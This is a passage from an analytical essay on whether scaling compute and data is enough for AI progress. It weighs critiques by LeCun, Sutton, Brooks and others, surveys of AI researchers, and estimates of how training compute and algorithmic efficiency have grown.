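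That conclusion follows largely from defining intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. Someone forecasting which jobs AI will do has reason to care about a system's skill, however its developers achieved it.

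The defenders of scale can also reply that larger models learn more efficiently. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues makes it possible to check how far this goes. It gives the amount of text that models of different sizes need to reach a loss of 2.0, which is about Gopher's:

| Parameters | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.4 trillion |
| 70 billion | 430 billion |
| 700 billion | 230 billion |
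| No limit | 140 billion |

The first tenfold increase in size cuts the text needed by a factor of eight, but the second only halves it, and even an infinitely large model would need 140 billion tokens. *Headroom for AI development* estimates that a model trained on 10 trillion tokens uses about 10,000 times as much data as a person, which implies that a person learns from about a billion tokens. The comparison is rough, because the formula comes from models of up to 16 billion parameters and people learn from much more than words. Still, it supports Chollet's view, because on these numbers increasing size alone would never bring the text a model needs within a factor of 100 of what a person needs.

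A better reply is that large models can learn quickly once they are trained. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. On this view, pre-training corresponds to evolution, and the prompt to a person's experience. But Chollet's definition discounts skill that comes from built-in knowledge as well as skill that comes from experience, so reclassifying pre-training as built-in knowledge does not settle the matter. A model trained in the ordinary way would count against his view if it learned many truly unfamiliar tasks from as few examples as a person needs. He published a test, ARC, to look for this ability.

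Max Welling, of the University of Amsterdam, made a related point in reply to "The Bitter Lesson", calling the bias-variance tradeoff the most fundamental lesson of machine learning (quoted in Clark, 2019, *Import AI 143*). The tradeoff implies that whether to build in human knowledge depends on how much data there is. For example, someone might have ten slightly inaccurate measurements of how far a ball has fallen. If they know that the distance grows with the square of the time, they have only one number to estimate, and ten measurements are plenty. A flexible curve with ten adjustable numbers can fit all ten points, including their errors, and predict the eleventh very badly. With a million measurements, the flexible curve does just as well without any knowledge of physics.

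Welling gave self-driving cars as an example of a problem with too little data. Transformer reports that Waymo's system has now driven more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. Simulation turns compute into data, which supports the case for scale, but people had to build knowledge of roads and vehicles into the simulator, which is close to what Welling recommended. A car that learned to drive safely from recordings alone would have been better evidence against him. His argument is also compatible with Sutton's where data are plentiful, as they were for text.

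### Where the human work goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which argued that learning from data still required human ingenuity, but in a different place. People no longer designed edge detectors, but they designed the network, chose the training procedure and labelled enormous datasets. Brooks called leaving this work out of the comparison "sleight of hand". He concluded that researchers should consider the total cost of a solution, including the electricity. He noted that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

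Brooks's first example was the convolutional network, the design behind AlexNet. Its designers build in the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture. He thought a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation to train.

In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested this with the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and handles them much as a language model handles words. After training on about 300 million pictures, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks. It also took less compute to train, so Brooks was wrong on that point. However, when trained only on the roughly one million pictures in the standard ImageNet set, the same design did worse than comparable convolutional networks, as one would expect from Welling's argument.

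Brooks also warned that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was slowing down. Developers got around this by buying more chips, which supports his complaint that the approach would become too expensive for universities.

Evidence against his main claim is harder to find, since people design every system. The best evidence would be a single design that kept improving across many fields as compute grew, while the amount of human work stayed constant. The transformer has kept improving with more compute, and it has spread from translation to images, video and robotics with modest changes. But the companies that train transformers also employ many more researchers than they did in 2019, so the human work has grown too.

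### Predicting the world instead of text

In a May 2022 post, reproduced in *Human Level AI* (2022), Yann LeCun called scale "necessary but not sufficient", a milder view than might be expected of someone often cited as the leading opponent of scaling. He wrote that some of the missing concepts might be found soon, but that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive because nobody knew how many concepts were missing. His position is stronger than others' in that he expects these concepts to replace the language model as the core of the system, while others expect to add to it.

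He proposed a replacement in a position paper the same year. According to the summary *[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), the paper addresses how machines can learn about the world largely by observation, plan in a way that suits neural networks, and represent things at several levels of abstraction. It proposes a system of trainable modules, including a world model that predicts what will happen next. He did not present it as a finished design, and in ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun* he compared the paper to the principles of rocketry without the details.

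*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) argues that the way language models predict text does not carry over to video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are few enough of them, about 50,000 for GPT-3. Even a small gray image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,000 forms, which is too many for any model to usefully assign a probability to each possible video frame. Most of the detail in a video, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, is also unpredictable. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), uses one network to turn each frame into a shorter description and another to predict the next description from the current one. In training, the two should learn descriptions that keep what is predictable and drop the rest, much as the gas laws relate pressure to temperature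 and ignore individual molecules. The main difficulty is that the first network can give every frame the same description, which makes the predictions perfect but the descriptions useless.

His other premise is that a pure language model writes one token after another without planning. A system with a world model can predict the next state from the present state and an imagined action. It can therefore try out sequences of actions before taking any and choose the best, even in a situation it has never met. Without this kind of search, he argues, a language model will always handle some rare questions badly, even if developers train it on the common ones.

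One reply is that a language model may form a world model to predict text. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board or the rules. The network's internal activity came to represent the board, and it used this representation to play. In a later experiment, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York City almost perfectly, but the map researchers recovered from them was full of impossible routes. So a model can predict very well whether its internal model of its world is good or bad.

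The other reply is that reasoning models already do something like planning. LeCun answers that a system that generates many candidate answers and picks the best is "no longer" a pure language model, and that its search is very primitive. By that definition, the field's main advance of the past two years does not count against his claim. He describes the technique fairly, but these systems still learn most of what they know by predicting text. A forecaster in 2022 who took him to mean that language models were a poor starting point would have underestimated how far they would go.

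Some evidence also supports LeCun. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a version of his design built by Meta, moved unfamiliar objects on command. The rival approach, which generates every pixel, has produced Google's Genie 3, whose interactive worlds look real but last only a few minutes and allow few actions. If a pixel-generating model like this became the basis for robots that plan well in unfamiliar places, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view.

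He has acknowledged that he spent at least ten years trying to make networks learn by predicting video, and did not expect the method to succeed mainly with text. Despite his doubts about language models, he thought human-level AI might be fairly close. Sarma and colleagues quote him as saying in 2024 that it would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

### Learning from experience instead of text

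Many readers were surprised that Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", does not regard language models as its best example. His September 2025 interview with Patel opens with the question of whether language models are a dead end. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) lists his main objections: they use compute inefficiently, depend on human data that cannot keep growing, have no true model of the world and do not learn continually.

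The objection about data follows most directly from the essay, which favors methods that can use ever more computation. A method that needs human text can use only as much computation as the supply of text allows. At 20 tokens per parameter, 100 times more compute takes 10 times more text, and 10,000 times more compute takes 100 times more text. People do not write any faster as chips get cheaper each year. An agent that learns from its own actions, by contrast, makes new data for as long as it runs.

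The objection about continual learning also concerns compute. Developers freeze a model's parameters after training, so it learns nothing from the computation it later uses to answer questions. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton adds that generative models cannot evaluate their own results. When their output is good, he says, it is usually because of the material they learned from.

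Patel replied that imitation learning and reinforcement learning (RL) are continuous with each other: "Imitation learning is just short horizon RL" (Dwarkesh Podcast). A model that predicts a token and gets a score for it has in effect played a very short game. He also compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were a sensible way to start an industrial civilization. Training on text makes a model capable enough to attempt hard problems, and it can then learn from its successes and failures.

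Developers train reasoning models according to that plan. They give the models tasks in mathematics or programming that a computer can check, and reward correct answers. Transformer credits this training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, which supports Sutton's argument for learning from experience and Patel's argument for starting with text.

Sutton's best precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games and beat the strongest specialized programs. David Silver, who led that work and studied under Sutton, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to reach superintelligence the same way. But games suit the method unusually well, because a computer can simulate them perfectly and they always have a clear result. Sutton would be right about the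 starting point if Silver's systems overtook language models on a wide range of practical work, and wrong if models that began with human text went on learning from experience, without limit and while in use.

### Falling returns to size

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argues that the returns to size are falling. In one sense, anyone who accepts the scaling laws agrees, because under those laws each equal increase in size lowers a model's loss by less. But falling returns are a reason for developers to look elsewhere only if the gains are no longer worth their cost, and defenders of scale say they still are. A small fall in loss can bring a valuable new ability, so a larger model that earned back its extra cost would be evidence against looking elsewhere, even if its loss had hardly fallen.

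Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue mathematically that enlarging a single model is the wrong approach. They recommend systems of several specialized agents, with a router that sends each task to the right one. They begin with what they call the average trap. Suppose a model has one parameter, whose best value is 0 for one task and 10 for another. If the error is the squared distance from the best value, a single model has the lowest average error at 5, where its error on each task is 25. Two specialists, one set to 0 and the other to 10, would have no error.

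The conflict in this example also disappears if the single model is enlarged to two parameters and can identify which task it faces. The proof that a router with specialists learns exponentially faster assumes that the tasks have already been divided up correctly and that the router makes almost no mistakes, while the single model has to learn without such help. Most of the advantage comes from information that only the router and specialists are given. In practice, the specialists are usually language models, so better language models would improve these systems too.

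### Scale and a few breakthroughs

The moderate version may be the most common view among researchers. *The Man Who Can't Be Moved* cites Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that most researchers agree that the current paradigm is enough for an enormous economic impact, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will need further breakthroughs.

Yoshua Bengio has long defended a version of this view. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a short piece on deeplearning.ai, he attributed recent advances largely to brute force and asked whether better hardware and more data were all that remained. *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, a post on his website, argues that language models reason unreliably, that more scaling is unlikely to fix this, and that human-level reasoning needs additional inductive biases, meaning assumptions that people build into a network's design.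 Large models would still have a major role.

Its main evidence was the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. This was good evidence because the models compared differed mainly in size, but a larger model could still refute it. Jason Wei and others at Google tried eleven of the tasks on a model trained with five times as much compute. Performance kept getting worse on four of them but improved again on six, so the decline on those six was temporary and not a limit of scale.

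Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, talks about dividing effort between scaling and innovation. The publication Transformer quotes his estimate that there is a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing, the alternative being that existing techniques will scale up to AGI "with some innovation". Dividing effort is a sensible hedge for a company, but it is not a forecast. His probability estimate is closer to one, but both of the outcomes he describes include new ideas and differ only in how big those ideas are.

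The moderate version is the hardest to judge because every advance contains some new idea, and nobody has said in advance how new an idea must be to count as a breakthrough. Both sides can cite reasoning models as evidence, as Marta and Tom did, because the reinforcement learning behind them dates from the 1980s, but developers had to find a new way to apply it to language models.

The claim that AGI requires new ideas is hard to disprove. If progress stalls, supporters can say the breakthrough has not come yet, and if progress continues, they can credit some improvement in method. They would be proved wrong only if someone reached AGI by enlarging an old model and changing nothing else. No company would try that, because every company adopts whatever improvements it can find, and using an old design would waste money.

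To make the claim testable, the person making it would have to name the missing ability and say which methods count as current. For example, Hassabis could predict that no transformer trained by next-token prediction and reinforcement learning, with its parameters frozen after training, will be able to learn a new profession on the job. He would be wrong if such a model did. If the first system to succeed updated its parameters as it worked, he could fairly say that a new idea had been needed.

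### Whether the transformer will be replaced

Much of the argument in 2026 is about the transformer, which dates from 2017. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. This shows that a leading company thinks it is worth looking for a replacement. But the search costs little compared with training large models, so a company might fund it even while expecting it to fail.

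Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to found Unreasonable Labs, is more definite. He told Transformer that language models cannot produce truly new ideas. He compared a language model to a net: more data and parameters make it denser, but there are always holes. Like Marcus, he proposes joining the language model to a symbolic system. His company showcased a strong, light and flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. Two of Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and thought the result looked similar. Researchers had published on such structures for decades, so the example was a poor test of whether either system could produce new ideas.

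The companies that build world models are further along, but they also need scale. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, described today's general-purpose world models as roughly equivalent to GPT-2. To improve them as much as GPT-3 improved on GPT-2, developers will need far more data, and some startups already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion. If these designs succeed, they will probably be large models trained on enormous datasets, and Sutton's essay will apply to them as much as it does to the transformer.

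Transformer itself predicts that language models will cross some threshold of general intelligence before any rival is ready. It also reports speculation that a new paradigm is necessary but that people may not have to find it themselves. If a scaled-up language model invented its own successor, people could cite it in support of both Branwen's view that scale is enough and LeCun's view that a new idea is needed.

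## What surveys of researchers found

Sutton, Marcus and LeCun are well known partly for their views on scale, so they may not represent the field. Since 2012, several groups have surveyed larger numbers of researchers about scale. Many respondents gave compute much of the credit for past progress, but few believed that scaling up existing methods would be enough, so the wording of each question matters a great deal.

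### Imagining more or less of each input

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013, when AlexNet was new. Earlier surveys on the future of AI had been very small, with 21 respondents at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence and 35 at another conference in 2011. The 2012–2013 survey asked which kinds of work might contribute most to human-level AI. According to *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), some algorithmic approaches ranked highest, followed by computing hardware and then data. But respondents were comparing hardware with particular approaches, so the ranking does not show whether they thought more compute would matter more than better methods in general.

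AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked more detailed questions. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. It asked them to imagine that the past decade had brought less of one input, such as funding, and to estimate how much less progress AI would have made. Each person received three of the five questions at random, and between 59 and 71 people answered each one. The group asked almost the same questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which 738 of about 4,271 researchers answered at least in part.

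| Imagined change over the past decade | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

These figures add up to 210% in 2016 and 220% in 2022, so they can't be each input's share of the credit. The inputs overlap, since funding pays for researchers and hardware, and researchers produce the algorithms. Progress may also need several inputs at once, in which case halving any one of them would slow it a lot.

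The imagined cuts also differ in size. If hardware costs had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold, the same budget would buy a quarter of the compute, which amounts to two halvings, compared with one for funding. The 2022 respondents thought that halving the funding would have left 65% of the progress. If a second halving had the same effect, about 42% would be left, a loss of 58%, close to the 60% they gave for hardware. The same calculation with the 2016 answers gives a loss of 64%, well above the 50% given for hardware. So hardware may be at or near the top of the table only because the imagined cut was larger.

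The answer for algorithms is also hard to interpret, because someone with no theory might assume that half the algorithmic progress means half the overall progress. Respondents did not reason that way about researchers, since they thought half the researcher effort would have reduced progress by only 25% to 30%. The two answers are compatible if researchers often duplicate one another's work, because half as many would then still find well over half of the ideas.

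Between the two surveys, the estimates for hardware and data each rose by ten points, while those for researchers and funding fell by five. GPT-3 could have caused these changes by making researchers more impressed by scale, but so few people answered each question in 2016 that a ten-point change in a median could easily be chance.

In 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked experts how unlimited compute would affect progress. Gelles and colleagues report that a majority expected it to increase progress by 50% or more. With a 50% increase, the field would achieve in ten years what would otherwise take fifteen. That is a modest gain from unlimited compute, but "or more" could include people who expected a much larger one. The survey had no comparable question about data or talent, so the results don't show whether respondents thought extra compute would be more valuable than extra data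 or talent.

### The past decade and the next

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI researchers in the United States, mainly in June and July 2022, and asked separately about past and future progress. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from a list of about 31,000 potential respondents, so fewer than 2% took part. CSET left another 47 responses, collected through personal networks, out of the main analysis, but including them did not change the core results.

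Respondents rated how far they agreed that each of five factors had produced the past decade's progress, and then did the same for the next decade. Gelles and colleagues give the share who strongly agreed:

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
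| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Respondents rated each of the five factors separately and could strongly agree with all of them, which is why each column adds up to more than 200%. Some summaries misread these figures as votes for the most important factor. The figure for compute is 40%, but some of the other 60% may have agreed less strongly rather than expected compute to stop mattering.

Compute nevertheless fell from first place to fourth, and algorithms rose from last to first. These were the only two statistically significant changes. Respondents may have rated compute lower because they expected it to become too expensive, as Lohn and Musser forecast that year, or because they thought the easy gains from scale were over. They also had a personal stake in the value of new methods, because finding them is a researcher's job. The ratings alone don't show which of these reasons mattered.

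CSET also asked respondents about their most significant recent project. 90% rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. CSET concluded that talent is in some ways more important than compute for fostering AI research.

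That conclusion concerns the typical project. Most of the 2022 respondents were not training the largest models, and a field's most visible advances can depend on compute even if most of its projects do not. Researchers also adapt their work to the compute they have. One respondent wrote of choosing projects "where I'm not blocked by these things", and said there were several lifetimes' worth of them. This may partly explain why 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, although 76% had at least sometimes revised one.

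Academic and industry researchers gave surprisingly similar answers. Academics had spent less on compute, but the two groups reported about the same number of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project. This measure is imperfect because it counts an hour on an old, cheap GPU the same as an hour on a new one. The two groups were also about equally worried that a lack of compute would limit their future contributions, though academics more often said that their needs had grown faster than their access.

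How much compute people used was more closely related to their views. Heavy users were more likely to agree that compute had driven progress and would continue to. They may have learned this from experience, or chosen compute-heavy work because they already believed it.

Very few respondents worked at the largest scale. The survey's top category for computing use was more than 500,000 GPU-hours, and so few people chose it that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the category below, which began at about 50,000. Training GPT-3 would have fallen in the top category, since a chip performing 100 trillion operations a second would have needed over 800,000 hours to do it. The survey is therefore good evidence of what ordinary AI researchers thought in 2022, but weak evidence of what the people building the largest models thought.

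### What language researchers believed, and what they thought others believed

The most direct test of opinion on the sufficiency claim is a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) conducted it in May and June 2022 and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, they analyzed the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. This sample covers 5% of the roughly 6,300 people who met that standard.

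Respondents strongly or weakly agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. One statement was that, given the compute and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve any important real-world problem in NLP in practice. Only 17% agreed, strongly or weakly, but respondents had predicted 47% on average, the largest error on any statement in the survey.

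| Statement | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on other relevant sciences | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

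The word "any" makes the sufficiency claim very strong. Researchers who expected scale to solve nine out of ten important problems should have disagreed with it, as should those who thought existing techniques needed a small improvement. The 17% who agreed therefore don't include everyone who thought scale was promising. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI, so at least about 40% must have believed this while rejecting the sufficiency claim. On this evidence, most NLP researchers shared LeCun's belief that scale is not sufficient.

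Those who rejected the claim disagreed about what was missing. Half of the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as diagrams of a sentence's grammar, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% thought the same of inductive biases designed by experts. These statements are easier to accept than the sufficiency claim because they need to hold for only one important problem. Even so, about a third of respondents must have rejected the sufficiency claim without thinking that linguistic structure was necessary. They may have thought that new learning methods were needed instead.

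When asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, 33% of respondents chose better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. This was the most popular answer, though respondents had expected it to be hardware and data scaling. 61% also thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, who thought that even the most-cited systems of 2022 did not meet that standard.

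#### Whether the gap is real

Part of the gap between 17% and 47% could come from how the survey collected predictions. Respondents chose one of five ranges, such as 40–60%, and the averages were calculated from the midpoints of those ranges. Someone with no idea what colleagues thought might choose the middle range, which counts as 50%. Enough of these guesses would pull every average towards 50%, which may be partly why this one was 47%.

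About half of the respondents agreed with each of the statements about linguistic structure and inductive biases, so people who guessed 50% would have been almost exactly right, but the average predictions were at least 12 points too low. This shows that NLP researchers really did overestimate their colleagues' faith in scale and underestimate their faith in built-in knowledge.

Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models did not reflect what most of the field believed. Social media may have contributed, since enthusiastic posts about a new model can reach far more people than quiet doubts. The sample may exaggerate this effect, because 37% of respondents found the survey through Twitter and had probably seen more of those posts than their colleagues.

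Respondents who were more confident in their predictions about colleagues were not more accurate. The few who were completely confident were wrong by an average of 20.9 percentage points, the most of any group, while those who were only slightly confident had the smallest average error, 18.5 points. So a forecaster should look for a survey before relying on a prominent researcher's claim about what "most researchers" think about scale.

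#### Who held which view

The complaint that the field focuses too much on scale was only partly about whether scale works. Across the survey's topics, it correlated most strongly with the belief that private firms have too much influence, at 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the answers rise and fall together perfectly. People who worried about the carbon footprint of large models were also more likely to make the complaint (0.38).

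Respondents who believed that a model trained only on text could understand language were more likely to accept the sufficiency claim (0.30) and less likely to think that scale received too much attention (−0.35). Both relationships were moderate. The combination of opinions that best separated respondents ran from enthusiasm for large models to doubt about them. It accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in the answers, so the field did not divide neatly into camps for and against scale.

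Academics and industry researchers differed on some related questions. Among academics, 82% thought that private firms had too much influence, compared with 58% in industry. Academics were also more likely to favour learning from other sciences (85% to 68%). Because 73% of respondents were academics and 22% worked in industry, the overall results lean towards academic opinion. That does not explain all of the errors respondents made in predicting their colleagues' views. They predicted that 53% would favour learning from other sciences, well below even the 68% in industry who did.

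No demographic group's answers differed very much from everyone else's. The strongest correlation, with a magnitude of 0.25, was between working in industry and answers to the question about private firms. However, men and women disagreed on some questions about method. For example, 65% of women and 42% of men thought explicit linguistic structure was necessary.

### The AAAI panel

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people answered an accompanying survey. About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment, and about a fifth were students. The best-known result is that 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, as reported in The Decoder's *Most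 AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

The question covered current AI approaches in general, but The Decoder's headline narrows it to language models, and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports the result as a judgment on scaling up large language models. A researcher who thought that language models alone would never reach AGI, but that a larger combination of language models, reinforcement learning and robotics would, should have chosen "likely". The result therefore expresses a broader doubt than the press reports suggest.

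The press also made the doubt sound stronger than it was. Someone who gives scaling a 25% chance of producing AGI might call it unlikely to do so, but would not call it a dead end. Respondents chose between verbal categories, which people interpret differently, and it was unclear exactly what counted as "current approaches". They may have disagreed, for example, about whether the term included reasoning models, which were still new in early 2025.

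It is also uncertain how many people the 76% is based on. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and no topic with a published count attracted everyone. Slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, chose the questions on reasoning, and 31%, or about 150, chose those on robots and other AI systems with bodies. Live Science nevertheless reports the result as the view of 76% of all 475 respondents. People who choose to answer questions about AGI may have stronger opinions on it than those who skip them.

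AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning. Symbolic techniques are the explicit rules and logic that Marcus wants to combine with neural networks. Of those who answered, 61.8% said 50% or more, and 38.2% said 25% or less. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority of members, like Marcus, did not think neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence.

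However, it isn't clear what it means for a system to be 50% symbolic. The percentage could refer to the computation, the program code or the number of components. When a language model writes and runs a short program, for example, almost all of the computation still happens in a neural network. Two researchers who expected the same system could therefore have given very different percentages.

Respondents also thought the public overestimated AI. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter chaired by Rodney Brooks in the panel's report, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality. 74% agreed that hype was driving the direction of research, which resembles the NLP researchers' complaint about scale. But the survey asked how the mismatch was hindering research, which presupposes that it was. Only 36% of respondents chose this topic, and the chapter warns of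 the resulting bias.

The 76% figure also fits Noam Brown's remark that most researchers expect AGI to need further breakthroughs, but it doesn't test his claim about economic impact.

### Why the results do not form a time series

The surveys asked different questions, so their results don't show that the field was losing faith in scale. In 2022, 59% of respondents credited compute, and in 2025, 76% doubted that scaling would be enough.

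| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI experts | What might contribute most to human-level AI | Future | Some algorithmic approaches first, then hardware, then data |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | Progress lost if there had been less of one input | Past decade | Hardware 50%, algorithms 50% |
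| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | AI experts | Effect of unlimited compute on progress | Future | Most expected a gain of 50% or more |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | Progress lost if there had been less of one input | Past decade | Hardware 60%, algorithms 50% |
| CSET, 2022 | AI researchers in the United States | Whether progress results from more compute | Past decade and next decade | 59% strongly agreed for the past, 40% for the future |
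| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Active NLP researchers | Whether scaled-up existing techniques can solve any important NLP problem | This century | 17% agreed |
| AAAI, published 2025 | AI researchers, mostly academic | Whether scaling up current approaches will yield AGI | No date | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |

The figures of 59% and 17% come from surveys that ran within a few weeks of each other, so a change of opinion over time can't explain the difference. One researcher could easily have given all the answers that seem to conflict. Suppose she thinks that faster chips made the past decade's progress possible, that larger models will keep improving, and that a machine as capable as a person will also need a better form of memory. She would strongly agree with CSET's statement about the past. She would reject the sufficiency claim if she thought some important language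 problem also required that memory, and she would tell AAAI that scaling current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI.

The surveys also covered different groups of researchers. NeurIPS and ICML attract people who work on machine learning, while AAAI has always included researchers who work on logic, planning and other symbolic methods. Support for symbolic AI could therefore rise from one survey to the next only because different people answered. Some surveys cover only one country or one branch of the field.

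Wording can change the results a lot even when the same population is surveyed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers in which the forecast date for machines that could do every task was almost 70 years earlier than the date for machines that could do every job, though the two events are nearly the same. If such a small change in a question can move the answer by decades, the difference between "any important problem in NLP" and "AGI" could easily account for a gap of many percentage points.

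It is also hard to tell how respondents differ from people who did not answer. Grace and colleagues checked for such differences in their own survey and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. If so, the true share of NLP researchers who accepted the sufficiency claim could be even lower than 17%. But people who are optimistic about AI are not necessarily optimistic about scale, so the true share could also be higher.

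The two AI Impacts surveys come closest to a proper series, because the group asked authors from the same conferences nearly the same questions each time. In 2022 it also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey, to compare the same people's answers over time. A record of researchers' predictions would also help with comparisons over time, and most of those who answered the AAAI questions on hype wanted the field to keep one and check it regularly.

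## How much of the progress came from compute and how much from better methods

Most of the researchers who answered CSET's 2022 survey strongly credited compute for the past decade's progress, and about half expected better algorithms to contribute as much in the next. Measurements now exist to check both views, and they are good for compute but much rougher for methods.

### The growth of training compute

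Training AlexNet in 2012 took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly a billion times as many. Both estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. Across 428 notable models since 2010, it found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.7 a year (90% confidence interval 4.3 to 5.2). For the largest language models, its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or about 10,000 in total. The rate varies slightly with the selection of models, and Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends a factor of 4 to 5 a year as a summary.

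Most of this growth came from spending. The cost of training the largest models has grown about 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the yearly growth in compute. The falling price of computation, on which Sutton based "The Bitter Lesson", accounts for only about a quarter of that growth on a log scale.

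These rates are well below the doubling every 3.4 months that Lohn and Musser used in 2022, a figure OpenAI had published in 2018. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used about ten times as much data and found a doubling time closer to six months, or growth of 4 times a year instead of more than 11. Lohn and Musser calculated that the faster trend implied a training run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021. The first model in Epoch AI's list trained with that much compute is Grok 3, from February 2025.

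### Effective compute

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Researchers combine progress in compute and methods into one measure, effective compute, which Anson Ho's Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute times the gain in efficiency.

Suppose that compute grows 4 times in a year and that efficiency grows 3 times. A developer can then train a model as good as one that would have needed 12 times the compute with last year's methods. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth have to be worked out with logarithms:

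compute's share = ln 4 / ln 12 = 1.39 / 2.48 ≈ 56%

After two years, compute has grown 16 times, efficiency 9 times and effective compute 144 times, and compute's share is still 56%.

### Measuring the gain from better methods

In principle, researchers could separate the effects of methods and hardware by running new methods on old computers and old methods on new ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this in 2020 for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Solvers from 2019 on computers from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). In that field, better programs had therefore helped about as much as better machines.

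A computer from 2012 would never finish training a large language model, but researchers can test newer methods on an older, smaller network. In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt a network for reading handwritten digits that LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989. He kept it the same size and modernized its training, and the error rate fell by 60%.

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The figure is fairly trustworthy because it comes from real training runs, but it doesn't measure how much compute newer methods save at higher levels of performance.

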